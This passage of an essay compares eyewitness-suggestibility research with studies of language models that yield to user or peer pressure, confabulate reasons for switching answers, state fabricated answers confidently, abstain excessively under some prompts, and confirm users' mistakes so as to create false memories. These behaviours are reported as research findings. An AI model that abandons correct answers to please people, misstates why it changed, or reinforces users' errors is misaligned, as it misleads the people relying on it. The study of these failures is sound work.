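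This seems to contradict the experiment with images, in which a plain statement of the wrong answer swayed most models more than a user who stressed being sure. GPT-5.4-Mini adopted the wrong answer after 79% of plain statements given with the question, but after only 18% of claims made with conviction. The results may be compatible, because a plain statement is already firm. It presents the answer as a fact, while "I'm convinced that" draws attention to the fact that it is someone's opinion. The experiments also used different kinds of question, and paraphrasing changed the ranking of the weaker forms of pressure in the image experiment.

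A user's tone can also affect how well a model's confidence predicts its errors. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025) asked older open models to forecast how unfinished conversations would end, such as whether a negotiation would lead to a deal. A wrong suggestion from the user lowered Qwen2 72B's accuracy by 21 percentage points, or by 17 if the user claimed to be only about 20% sure. LLaMA 3.1 8B lost 45 points without this hedge and 48 with it.

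The researchers converted the models' confidence into estimated probabilities of being right. These estimates had better (lower) Brier scores when users made suggestions, even wrong ones. This may be partly because a model that is nearly always wrong is easy to predict. Estimating 50% for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25 if a model is right half the time, while estimating 10% for every answer gives 0.09 if it is right 10% of the time, even though neither estimate separates right answers from wrong ones.

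The benefit disappeared when users hedged accurately. If users who said they were 20% sure were right 20% of the time, the estimates were slightly worse with their suggestions than without them. Hedging can therefore protect a model's accuracy while making its confidence less reliable. Only 1.5% of the models' explanations mentioned the suggestion, so they seldom helped users notice its influence.

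### Models and witnesses under challenge

PARROT resembles the part of the Gudjonsson scale that scores how often people accept suggestions, called yield. Asking a model only "Are you sure?" is closer to the part called shift, which scores how often people change their answers after criticism. Most of the longer tests mix the two, because the user both objects and argues for another answer.

Criticism tends to make witnesses less sure and may leave them with no answer they trust. A model can instead switch straight to a confident new answer. After a user questioned one diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that the symptoms were "actually MORE consistent with bacterial cellulitis". In every collapse in SPINE, the model states the false claim unconditionally, so a user who reads only that reply sees no sign of the earlier disagreement.

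The numerical evidence for this difference is weaker. PARROT and Kumaran and colleagues' experiment both measured confidence across a fixed set of options, where any probability that one option loses must go to the others. With two options, if confidence in the first falls from 0.8 to 0.2, confidence in the second must rise from 0.2 to 0.8, whereas a witness can lose confidence in both. The medical conversations and SPINE left more room for doubt, but the models were not asked how confident they were. An experiment that offered "I don't know" as an option and asked for a confidence rating after every objection would give a fairer comparison.

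Naming another answer may be enough to make a model more confident in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time. Conflicting answers cannot all be right, so its confidence in them should add up to no more than 1. The total often exceeded 1, and on average it was larger for questions the model had answered wrongly. A user who proposes an alternative may therefore influence the model most on questions it knows little about.

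Like a witness, a model may change its answer only to satisfy the questioner, and the written reasoning in SPINE offers some evidence of this. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on false facts, the correct position still appeared in 83% of the reasoning that Tang and colleagues could examine, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The effects of changing an answer can also last longer in a person than in a model. A witness who gives up a right answer may remember the replacement at trial. When a model changes its answer, its parameters stay the same, so the next user who starts a new conversation may well get the original answer.

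## What makes models yield: control conditions and studies of their internals

A model that drops a right answer because several speakers disagree looks like a person giving in to a group. Psychologists distinguish between people who give in because they want to be accepted (normative conformity) and people who give in because they think the others may know better (informational conformity). Deuker, Müller and colleagues (2013), in *Playing nice*, apply this distinction to memory, separating people who go along with a group's version of events despite remembering better from those who take it as information.

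In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but the participant answered last, after other people in the room had all given the same wrong answer on Asch's instructions (*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*). *The power of social influence*, which replicates the experiment, reports that on average 35% of Asch's participants followed the six others.

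Researchers still disagree about why people conform. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* argues that Asch's participants responded mainly to the information in the other answers. *Majority rules* cites evidence that letting people answer in private reduces normative conformity, which is going along with others to gain their approval. But *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* describes separating the two motives as a persistent challenge. With a language model, an experimenter can go further and remove the other people altogether.

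### Removing the speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. After a model had answered, they inserted six lines that all gave the wrong answer it had ranked most likely, then asked again. In some versions each line had a speaker, such as "Person 1: The answer is B." In the speaker-free version, the model saw only "The answer is B." six times. They also ran every version with lines that gave the right answer.

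| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers abandoned, lines wrong | Right answers abandoned, lines right |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check, no lines | 10.3% | – |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | – |
| Six lines, no speaker | 66.5% | 25.7% |
| Six numbered people | 57.4% | 24.8% |
| Six named people in conversation | 66.8% | 16.2% |
| Panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 15.7% |

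The models gave up two thirds of their right answers although nobody had disagreed with them. Attributing the six lines to numbered people had less effect than naming no speaker, and attributing them to an expert panel added only 13 percentage points. Rewording each line made almost no difference. When the lines named an option that did not exist, the models gave up only 15.2% of their right answers, so they usually needed a real alternative to switch to.

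The right-hand column suggests that speakers matter somewhat more than Hu and Qu conclude. Models abandoned a quarter of their right answers even when the speaker-free lines repeated those answers. The models cannot have been following the text in these cases, so the inserted lines seem to disrupt the models' answers regardless of content. Subtracting this disruption leaves an effect of about 41 points for the speaker-free lines and 64 for the expert panel. By this rough measure, the panel adds 23 points, but the speaker-free lines still produce nearly two thirds of the panel's effect.

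When the options were hidden and the models had to answer in their own words, two of them abandoned 75.4% of their right answers after the speaker-free lines. They abandoned about 49% after a baseline request to double-check, so the speaker-free lines raised the rate by only 26.5 points.

How the text was labelled mattered more than whether a person was speaking. In another test, Hu and Qu kept the six lines the same and changed a short label in front of them. The two models abandoned 99% of their right answers when the label was "a retrieved reference", 92% when it was "a person" and 52% when it was an unrelated random string. This resembles informational conformity, except that the models also abandoned about half their right answers with the random string, which provides no evidence.

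The same two models also saw different numbers of wrong lines.

| Wrong lines | Each line from a different named speaker | Same line repeated, no speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 68.6% | 81.4% |
| 6 | 62.7% | 74.7% |

More repetitions changed fewer answers, which counts against Hu and Qu's suggestion that models may treat repetitions as independent pieces of evidence. The most effective text was a single line that stated the wrong answer as a fact. Adding a name may weaken such a line by marking it as somebody's opinion, much as "I'm convinced that" seemed to do in the experiment with images. The percentages depend on details of the prompt. Six unlabelled lines changed 97% of right answers in the test of labels but 75% here, with the same models and question sets.

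### Confidence in the new answer

When Hu and Qu's models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, they gave the new answer an average probability of 0.92. Before the switch, the right answer had averaged 0.90 and the suggested wrong one 0.06. The pressure therefore moved the models' confidence to a different answer but hardly changed how confident they were, so someone who checks only the final probability would miss most of these errors.

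A model's initial confidence poorly predicted which answers would change. Its median AUROC for predicting a harmful flip was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, and the values ranged from below chance to about 0.9 depending on the model and the questions. Even when a model had initially given the correct answer a probability above 0.99, the speaker-free lines changed its answer more than half the time.

These are token probabilities, which users do not see. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four of the same models to state their confidence from 1 to 10. Models that switched answers after six simulated peers all disagreed with them reported slightly lower confidence than models that switched after receiving mixed answers. Users might therefore see some doubt in the stated confidence that the probabilities do not reflect. Hu and Qu's models also stated their confidence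 as a number, but the researchers did not analyse it.

The title of Qu and colleagues' paper refers to another result. Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful flips from 15.6% to 62.9%, but unanimous right peers raised useful flips only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Much of this difference may come from the baseline, which already favoured the right answer because three peers gave it and the other three each gave a different wrong one. That left less room for right peers to help. In the speaker-free test, six wrong lines overturned 66.5% of right answers, and six right lines corrected 63.1% of wrong ones.

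The models' explanations seldom gave the real reason they had switched answers. After lines with no speaker, 95% of explanations gave reasons drawn from the subject of the question, and 2.9% cited people or a consensus that did not exist. Witnesses influenced by feedback often deny its influence too, but these models also confabulated a reason.

### Evidence that some pressure is social

Repeating a sentence to a model involves no social disapproval, so testing for a preference for agreeing with people requires another method. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a choice with no right answer. They told six models that a group was voting on whether to display an apple or a banana, assigned each model a private preference, and said that the colleagues it had consulted preferred the other fruit. They varied whether the ballot was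 secret.

Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when everyone could see their vote. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to this, but it conformed much more when the prompt said that the vote would count in its performance review. Neither a visible vote nor a performance review provides information about fruit, so informational conformity does not easily explain these changes. The models may have been imitating how an employee would behave, but their answers would still depend on social cues.

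Bito and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of conformity inside Llama 3.1 70B. In people, the two rely on different brain mechanisms, as Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) report in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*. In the model's earlier layers, making the ballot public shifted the activations in a different direction from saying that the colleagues had inspected the room. But the two prompts were worded differently, and the wording alone could explain the difference.

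The fruit vote shows that social cues can change a model's choice, but that choice didn't depend on anything the models knew. In the speaker-free control, models gave up knowledge even without such cues. An experiment that varied the secrecy of the ballot on factual questions would test whether social cues also make models give up what they know.

### Knowledge against pressure

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, describe yielding as a contest between a model's knowledge and a social signal. Across 15 models, those that yielded more often to an authoritative user also tended to yield more often to three agreeing agents, but one rate explained only 31% of the variation in the other.

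They measured the contest in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The strength of its knowledge, I, and of the social signal, S, are

I = score of the true answer − score of the false answer, both without pressure

S = score of the false answer with pressure − its score without pressure

The model should yield when S is greater than I. A straight line through a plot of S against I separated yielding from resistance with 90% accuracy for InternLM3-8B, 86% for Qwen2.5-7B and 73% for Llama 3.1 8B.

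Much of this accuracy follows from the definitions. Suppose the true answer scores 10 and the false one 6, so I is 4. If pressure adds 5 to the false answer and leaves the true one unchanged, S is 5 and the false answer wins 11 to 10. S being greater than I then only restates that the false answer scored higher.

In some cases, pressure also changes the true answer's score. For InternLM3-8B, the fitted line was S = 0.87I − 7.0. When I is 4, the model would be expected to yield even if pressure lowered the false answer's score from 6 to 3. It could do so only if the true answer's score also fell, from 10 to below 3. Pressure may therefore work partly by lowering the true answer's score, which a comparison of S and I leaves out.

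Zhang and Chen also lack a control that states the false answer without attributing it to a speaker. They compare a prompt that contains social pressure with a neutral one, so S includes the effect of merely stating the false answer. Hu and Qu's results suggest that this effect could account for most of S.

Confidence protected some of the models against pressure much better than others. InternLM3-8B almost never yielded when the true answer's probability exceeded the false one's by more than 0.6. Qwen2.5-7B yielded to aggressive group pressure more than 60% of the time even when it had been almost certain.

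Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, looked for a better predictor. They took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added interfering text, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, it consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers agreed on Palis.

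Their measure also takes into account whether the model knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model gets the main question right, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it gets each of m related questions right. A model that always answers the main question correctly, but gets two related ones right 90% and 40% of the time, scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

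The score predicted resistance in all four models that Xu and colleagues tested. Among facts the models had always answered correctly, interference from other speakers lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 points for the 35% with the lowest scores, and by 11 to 19 points for the best-connected 35%, which had the highest scores. These losses are far smaller than the 66 points in the first test, which presumably used stronger interference.

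Accuracy rose markedly when one speaker told the truth. Xu and colleagues compare this with Asch's finding that a single dissenter makes it easier to resist a group, but accuracy may have risen simply because the dissenter put the right answer into the text. Hu and Qu tested lines with no speakers, and harmful flips still fell from 66.5% to 44.3% when three lines gave the right answer and three gave the wrong one.

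### How a model comes to answer an unanswerable question

Models also confabulate when no one has suggested a wrong answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how this happens in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The questions either had no known answer or came with a text that lacked the information needed to answer them.

The researchers looked at the scores a model gives to every possible first token of its reply. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as the start of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and they counted all others as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

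margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the models then wrote.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (average AUROC 0.81), so the scores contained signs that a question was unanswerable. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. The models also made the opposite mistake, abstaining on about 32% of answerable questions.

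Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from each part of the model. A model processes a prompt in successive layers. Each layer has attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes it further. Every part adds its output to a running total, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. For example, if the earlier parts add 6 and the later ones subtract 4, the margin is 2 and the model answers, but if the later ones subtract 7, the margin is −1 and it abstains.

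Contributions towards answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When it correctly abstained, the later layers pushed sharply against answering. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the drop after that was too small to reverse it.

The researchers then searched for the parts of the model responsible. They gave each part an adjustable gate that could reduce its output, and tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Next they pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. Nguyen and colleagues call parts that stayed open despite the push towards closed "commitment-promoting", and parts that stayed closed despite the push towards open "abstention-promoting". Together these parts make up the circuit,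 which is typically about 5% of the model.

Amplifying the commitment parts tenfold almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but amplifying the abstention parts even a thousandfold did not prevent all answers to unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention signals arrive late and are too weak to undo the earlier commitment.

The timing supports this account better than the labels do. Tuning closes a part's gate when that part makes answerable and unanswerable questions harder to tell apart, whether or not the part favours abstention. Removing either the abstention parts or the commitment parts made the models answer more often, but the AUROC fell by only 0.03 without the abstention parts, compared with 0.17 without the commitment parts. The abstention parts therefore seem to reduce answering in general, while the commitment parts carry much of the information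 about whether a question can be answered.

More moderate amplification fits this reading. Strengthening the abstention parts up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised abstention on answerable ones from 32% to 42%. In the terms used for witnesses, this moved the criterion without improving discrimination. A small network given the contributions separately discriminated better, making the right choice 81% of the time compared with 69% for the margin, so adding the contributions together loses some of the information the model has computed.

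The prompts in this study did not pressure the models to answer. Measuring the margin again with "you must answer" in the prompt would show whether this pressure strengthens the early commitment or weakens the late brake.

### When a familiar name switches off "can't answer"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a circuit that is active by default leads the model to say that it lacks the information to answer. When a question mentions something familiar to the model, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts) suppress this circuit and the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin does not suppress it, so the model declines to say what sport he plays.

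When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently replied that Batkin played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

The same thing can happen without intervention when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. Recognizing a person's name is a poor sign of knowing a particular fact about them, and a model that relies on recognition will confabulate most readily about people and subjects it has often encountered.

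This account places abstention first, whereas Nguyen and colleagues place it last. The two groups studied different models and kinds of question, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts. Both accounts may be right for the models and questions they cover. In each, the model contains signs that it should abstain, but something else outweighs or suppresses them.

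### Lasting memories and conversation text

People who yield to others may later remember the wrong answer as their own. *Social Conformity in Autism* tested participants' memories again after removing the influence that had misled them. Participants without autism still gave the wrong answer in 27.0% of trials where other people had influenced them and 19.2% of trials where a computer algorithm had. The figures for autistic participants were similar.

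A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so only the text carries over from one turn to the next. The model computes each reply from all of that text, including its own earlier answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversation history biased later replies in three model families, and notes that earlier hallucinations may influence what follows. Gemma was less likely to change an answer it could see, which helps when the answer is right. After a harmful flip, the visible answer is wrong, and the same tendency may keep the model from correcting it.

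A witness can forget that an answer began as a guess or came from someone else. The text in a model's context still records who said what, but the models in Hu and Qu's study often failed to use that information. Deleting the misleading text removes its influence on a model, whereas a witness's memory of a suggestion cannot be deleted.

### Small open models and large proprietary ones

Most of this evidence comes from small models because researchers need access to a model's token scores or activations. Hu and Qu's largest model had 9 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues extended their method to models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and reading the circuit still improved decisions about when to abstain. Anthropic could study the internals of its own proprietary model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that model is also small and dates from 2024.

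The results do not show how larger models would behave. Among the Qwen models, the rate of harmful flips after the lines with no speaker rose with size, from 62% at 1.5 billion parameters to 92% at 7 billion, but size did not predict the rate across model families. GPT-5 adopted an expert's false claim far less often than GPT-4 did, so a rate measured in one generation may not apply to the next.

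The speaker-free control does not require access to a model's internals. A researcher could ask a proprietary model the same question many times, with and without a speaker, and count the answers. Hu and Qu suggest adapting their method this way. If a user talks GPT-5 or Claude out of a right answer in a test without that comparison, researchers cannot separate the effect of the user from the effect of seeing another answer.

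## Question wording and interfaces that leave room for doubt

People who interview witnesses and people who use language models can both choose how they ask questions. They can make "I don't know" an acceptable answer, ask open questions before closed ones, or explain the consequences of a mistake. These changes should reduce forced guesses, but they may also prevent some right answers, and they don't necessarily make people or models less confident in the errors that remain.

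### Permission to say "I don't know"

The College of Policing's *Allowing uncertainty* (2020), guidance for police in England and Wales, advises officers to accept uncertain answers. If a witness says that something happened two or three hours ago, officers should not push for an exact time. If officers need an exact time for operational reasons, they should ask how sure the witness is and write down the vaguer answer too. The College rates the evidence for this advice as moderate. It cites three experiments on "don't know" responses, all with students, and five laboratory experiments in which people were less accurate when a computer made them answer more specifically.

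Interviewers call such permissions ground rules. *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children* (Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson, 2015) reviewed five of them. The interviewer may explain that they don't know what happened, say that some questions may be repeated, and invite the child to correct mistakes, say "I don't understand" or say "I don't know". Only the "I don't know" rule had been studied much.

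People may need to practise an interview rule rather than just hear it once. Earhart, Brubacher and colleagues (2024), in *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events*, interviewed 117 adults about an important event in their own lives, such as a wedding. One group heard no rules. A second group heard that they could say "I don't know" or "I don't understand" and should correct the interviewer. A third group heard the same rules and also practised these replies. One practice question was what they had eaten for lunch on a particular day in 2012.

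The interviewers then asked some questions that contained a mistake or an obscure word. Participants objected to these 46% of the time if they had heard no rules, 57% if they had heard them and 66% if they had practised them. Only the difference between practice and no rules was statistically reliable. Those who had practised also said "I don't know" more often, an average of 1.15 times per interview compared with 0.68.

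Earhart and colleagues couldn't check whether people's memories of their own lives were accurate, but Ali and colleagues could check answers in an earlier experiment that used a film. In that experiment, the rules did not improve overall accuracy, which was already about 90%. The rules did help people reject faulty questions that offered a choice, such as whether a woman paid by credit or debit card, but not open-ended faulty questions.

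"I don't know" can mean that a witness has forgotten a detail or that the detail was never there. The second meaning is more useful to police, but people often don't say when they mean it. Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*, showed 54 students a video of a burglary, then asked them ten answerable and ten unanswerable questions. All the students were allowed to say "I don't know". Half had also spent two to four minutes learning to pause before answering, look for more than one possible answer, consider where each came from and weigh their confidence in it.

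The trained students made up fewer answers to the unanswerable questions and more often said that the detail had not been in the video. Both effects were about 0.6 standard deviations. They did about as well as the untrained students on the answerable questions.

In a second experiment, Scoboria and colleagues replaced the training with a warning that some questions might not have an answer. Warned students answered fewer of the unanswerable questions, but their accuracy did not improve. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the warning seems to have raised the students' criterion for answering, while the training improved discrimination between questions with and without an answer.

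An interviewer can also ask what a witness meant by "I don't know". Fisico (2009), in *The effects of interviewer instructions and interviewee motivation*, found that asking this turned many of these replies into definite answers. Accuracy rose on unanswerable questions, presumably because people could now say that the detail was absent, but fell on answerable ones.

Telling people they may say "I don't know" can reduce accurate answers as well as inaccurate ones, as it did in a 2021 study of young maltreated children summarized in Palo Alto University's *Color coding, numbering, and “Wh”- questions in child interviews*. This instruction may also have less effect outside the laboratory. *An Examination of “Don't Know” Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children* analysed 76 transcripts of interviews with children who may have been abused, and found that the instruction made no difference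 on at least one measure of their responses.

These studies mostly counted answers and did not measure confidence. In *Sensitisation instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024), 422 people received misinformation about a mock crime, and half later received instructions meant to alert them to it. The instructions reduced the effect of the misinformation and made confidence a better guide to accuracy. They also reduced overconfidence among the most confident answers, which are the most likely to mislead a listener.

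### A "don't know" button for lineups

Witnesses at a lineup can say "I don't know", but few do so unprompted. In The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants, Weber and Perfect describe an experiment they published in 2012, in which 420 people watched a video of a crime and then decided whether a single photograph showed the offender. Only 2% of those who typed a reply in their own words wrote "don't know" or an equivalent, while 19% of those who had a "Don't know" button used it.

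The other experiment tested 439 people with six-person lineups. In both experiments, the decisions people made were more accurate when the "don't know" button was available, and the number of correct identifications did not fall. But people correctly rejected fewer lineups without the offender, because some chose "don't know" instead.

Weber and Perfect consider this loss unimportant because the witness does not pick an innocent suspect in either case. But a firm "he isn't there" could help clear that suspect. In a response to the article, Vallano and Charman point out that witnesses say "don't know" more often when the suspect is innocent, so that answer is also weak evidence of innocence.

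Vallano and Charman also warn that most changes to lineups that reduce false identifications turn out to reduce correct ones too. Early research found no such drop when police showed photographs one at a time, but later meta-analyses did. In the only replication so far, an unpublished study by Charman and Kekessie, the button reduced false identifications without reducing correct ones, even when the instructions strongly suggested that the witness should pick someone.

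Weber and Perfect prefer the button to a confidence rating because people rate their confidence after deciding, when they may already have begun to justify their choice. Police can use both. The button lets witnesses who can't decide avoid guessing, and a rating helps distinguish strong identifications from weak ones.

### Open questions and compulsory fields

Interviewing guidelines recommend that police start with an open invitation, such as "Tell me what happened", and leave specific questions until later. People then describe what they remember before a question can suggest details to them. They also tend to give more detailed and accurate answers to open questions than to yes/no or multiple-choice ones.

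Software often leaves little room for doubt. In *A critical analysis of gender-based violence reporting and evidence building applications*, Stevens, Bennett and colleagues (2024) examined 13 apps and websites on which people can record sexual assault, harassment or similar offences, sometimes for later use in court. None asked leading questions, and 12 asked at least one open question. But only three began with an open invitation, and only two gave ground rules such as permission to say "I don't know". Eight used closed formats such as drop-down menus or multiple-choice questions.

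A compulsory field puts the same pressure on a user as an interviewer who insists on an answer. Stevens and colleagues warn that requiring people to give details they don't remember can introduce errors and inconsistencies, which may later damage a victim's credibility. They do not report how many of the apps had compulsory fields, and they compared the apps with interviewing standards but did not measure the accuracy of users' reports. An investigator would also learn more from an explicit "I don't remember" than from a blank field, which the user may have overlooked.

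A strict format can have a similar effect on a language model. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for DOIs, the codes that identify scholarly papers. Under lenient rules, the model tended to avoid giving any. When the prompt required exactly three, the model hedged but still produced untrustworthy references in the required format.

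### Prompts that permit abstention or state the stakes

Permission to abstain worked well in the pain-rating experiment, where the transcripts clearly contained no answer. On ordinary factual questions, it can make a model decline many questions it could have answered correctly. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-CALM* using PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. They compared a prompt that only asked for an answer with one that told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

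They also tested a longer prompt, I-CALM, which asked for a confidence rating, stated a payoff for each outcome and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it give its best guess, to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. Their results for GPT-5 mini imply roughly these numbers per 100 questions.

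| Prompt | Right answers | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 45 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 | 26 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 9 |

Permission to abstain removed nearly nine in ten wrong answers, but also about half the right ones. Given the same permission, the much smaller Llama 3 8B abstained on 99.8% of the questions, which made it useless.

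Zong and colleagues call this excessive abstention, but whether GPT-5 mini abstained too much depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The I-CALM prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0.4 for abstaining, and deducted 1 for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 70%, since at 70% the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as for abstaining. Only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers under I-CALM were right, so it answered too often for these payoffs. It would have earned about 34 points per 100 questions with I-CALM and 45 with simple permission to abstain. If abstaining earned nothing, it would have earned about 16 with either prompt. I-CALM is the better choice only if a wrong answer loses fewer points than a right one gains.

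I-CALM made GPT-5 mini better at choosing which answers to withhold. With simple permission to withhold answers, the model withheld 87.7% of its wrong answers and 53.2% of its right ones, a difference of 34.5 points. With I-CALM, it withheld 63.6% of its wrong answers and 19.2% of its right ones, a difference of 44.4 points.

A simpler method worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini. The researchers asked for a confidence rating with every answer and kept only the highest-rated answers, as many as the model had given under I-CALM. This left about 38 right answers and 18 wrong ones. I-CALM did better with the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, and gave GPT-5 mini better-calibrated confidence. When Zong and colleagues varied the parts of the prompt, the payoff for abstaining had the largest effect.

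Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested more forceful wording on questions about images and documents. They made some questions unanswerable, for example by masking the relevant part of a picture. The standard wording allowed models to abstain but did not emphasize that option. The stronger wording stated the consequences of a wrong answer. The results below are for science and engineering questions.

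| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions, standard wording | Stronger wording | Right on answerable questions, standard wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 42% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 37% | 68% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4% | 18% | 50% | 47% |

The stronger wording barely reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy but lowered GPT-5's by more than 6 points. All three models still answered most of the unanswerable questions. They were more likely to abstain when evidence was missing than when it was damaged or contradictory. In the latter cases, they tried to interpret the evidence.

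Wording can also affect how confidently a model makes mistakes. When Ahmed and colleagues praised caution in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B made fewer confident errors but hedged more. At its higher reasoning setting, it was also slightly more accurate. Praise for competence made its answers shorter and riskier. The researchers tested only this model, so the result doesn't establish a general rule about praise, but it is a reason to measure confidence in other prompt experiments.

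### How users react to refusals and doubt

A prompt that makes a model abstain more often may make its users less satisfied. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States an AI's replies to 18 questions. Some participants saw nine right answers and nine plausible wrong ones. For others, the researchers replaced two or four of the answers with a statement that the AI was unable to answer.

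Participants were most satisfied with right answers and least satisfied with refusals. Wrong answers fell in between, even though participants rated them less accurate than right ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with unexplained refusals was about 1.2. Giving a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised this to 1.9 for people who saw two refusals, but made no reliable difference for people who saw four.

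Overall satisfaction was only slightly lower when the AI declined twice and gave reasons, averaging 3.21 across all replies, compared with 3.38 when it never declined. Participants had not chosen the questions and would not have to act on the answers, so their ratings may understate how much a real user would value a warning.

Refusals did not make participants rate the AI's other answers as more accurate. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that people do not see refusals as caution. But participants had no reason to trust the other answers more, because half of those answers were wrong however often the AI refused. If a model refused mainly when it would have been wrong, its remaining answers would be more reliable, and users might learn to notice this.

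People who strongly prefer definite answers gave lower overall ratings to AI systems that declined to answer. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they may be the users who most need refusals.

A model can hedge its answer instead of declining to give one. Nahar and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made users less confident in a model and less reliant on it. Relying less on the model protects users when its answer is wrong but may lead them to reject a right one, so hedges need to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Research suggests that people don't always think less of an adviser who expresses doubt, and that an adviser whose confidence varies from one prediction to the next can even seem more expert.

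Made-up answers stated without hedging can persuade people. In another study that Nahar and colleagues cite, an AI persona made up answers to unanswerable questions 52% of the time, and users accepted more than half of the made-up answers.

Developers can also instruct a model to express less doubt, and users may never see those instructions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how users rate sycophantic AI, used one prompt that told a model to minimize expressions of doubt and another that told it to back down whenever the user objected. With either prompt, a user could not judge how reliable an answer was from its lack of hedging.

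### Chatbots that confirm users' mistakes

When a chatbot questions a person or comments on their ideas, the person is in the position of the witness. Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, asked people misleading questions about a robbery. Immediately afterwards, the rate of false memories was 21.6% when the questions came in a survey, 26.8% when a chatbot asked them from a script, and 36.4% when a language model conducted the conversation. The last figure was nearly three times the rate in a control group.

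The language model also confirmed answers with replies such as "Your answer is correct", and it kept misleading people who were unsure whether one of the robbers had a tattoo. This resembles the forced-confabulation experiment in which confirmation turned more invented details into false memories. A week later, the rate was still about 37% for the language model but had risen to 29% for the survey, roughly halving the gap.

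Chan and colleagues' results show that a chatbot can create false memories if it asks misleading questions and confirms the answers, but not that every chatbot interviewer would. A chatbot that began with an open invitation and gave no feedback might do much better, and it could use the same neutral wording with every witness.

Confirmation from an AI can also raise people's confidence in a wrong idea. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule, which was that the numbers were even. Feedback that confirmed a participant's own rule made them less likely to discover the real one. Among people who never discovered it, confidence in their wrong rule rose by an average of 10.5 points after confirming feedback and fell by 15.8 points after feedback that went against it.

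In the whole sample, a GPT model without special instructions raised confidence about as much as the confirming feedback did, so a user may become surer of a mistake even if nobody designed the chatbot to flatter them.

### Eyewitness safeguards for chatbot users

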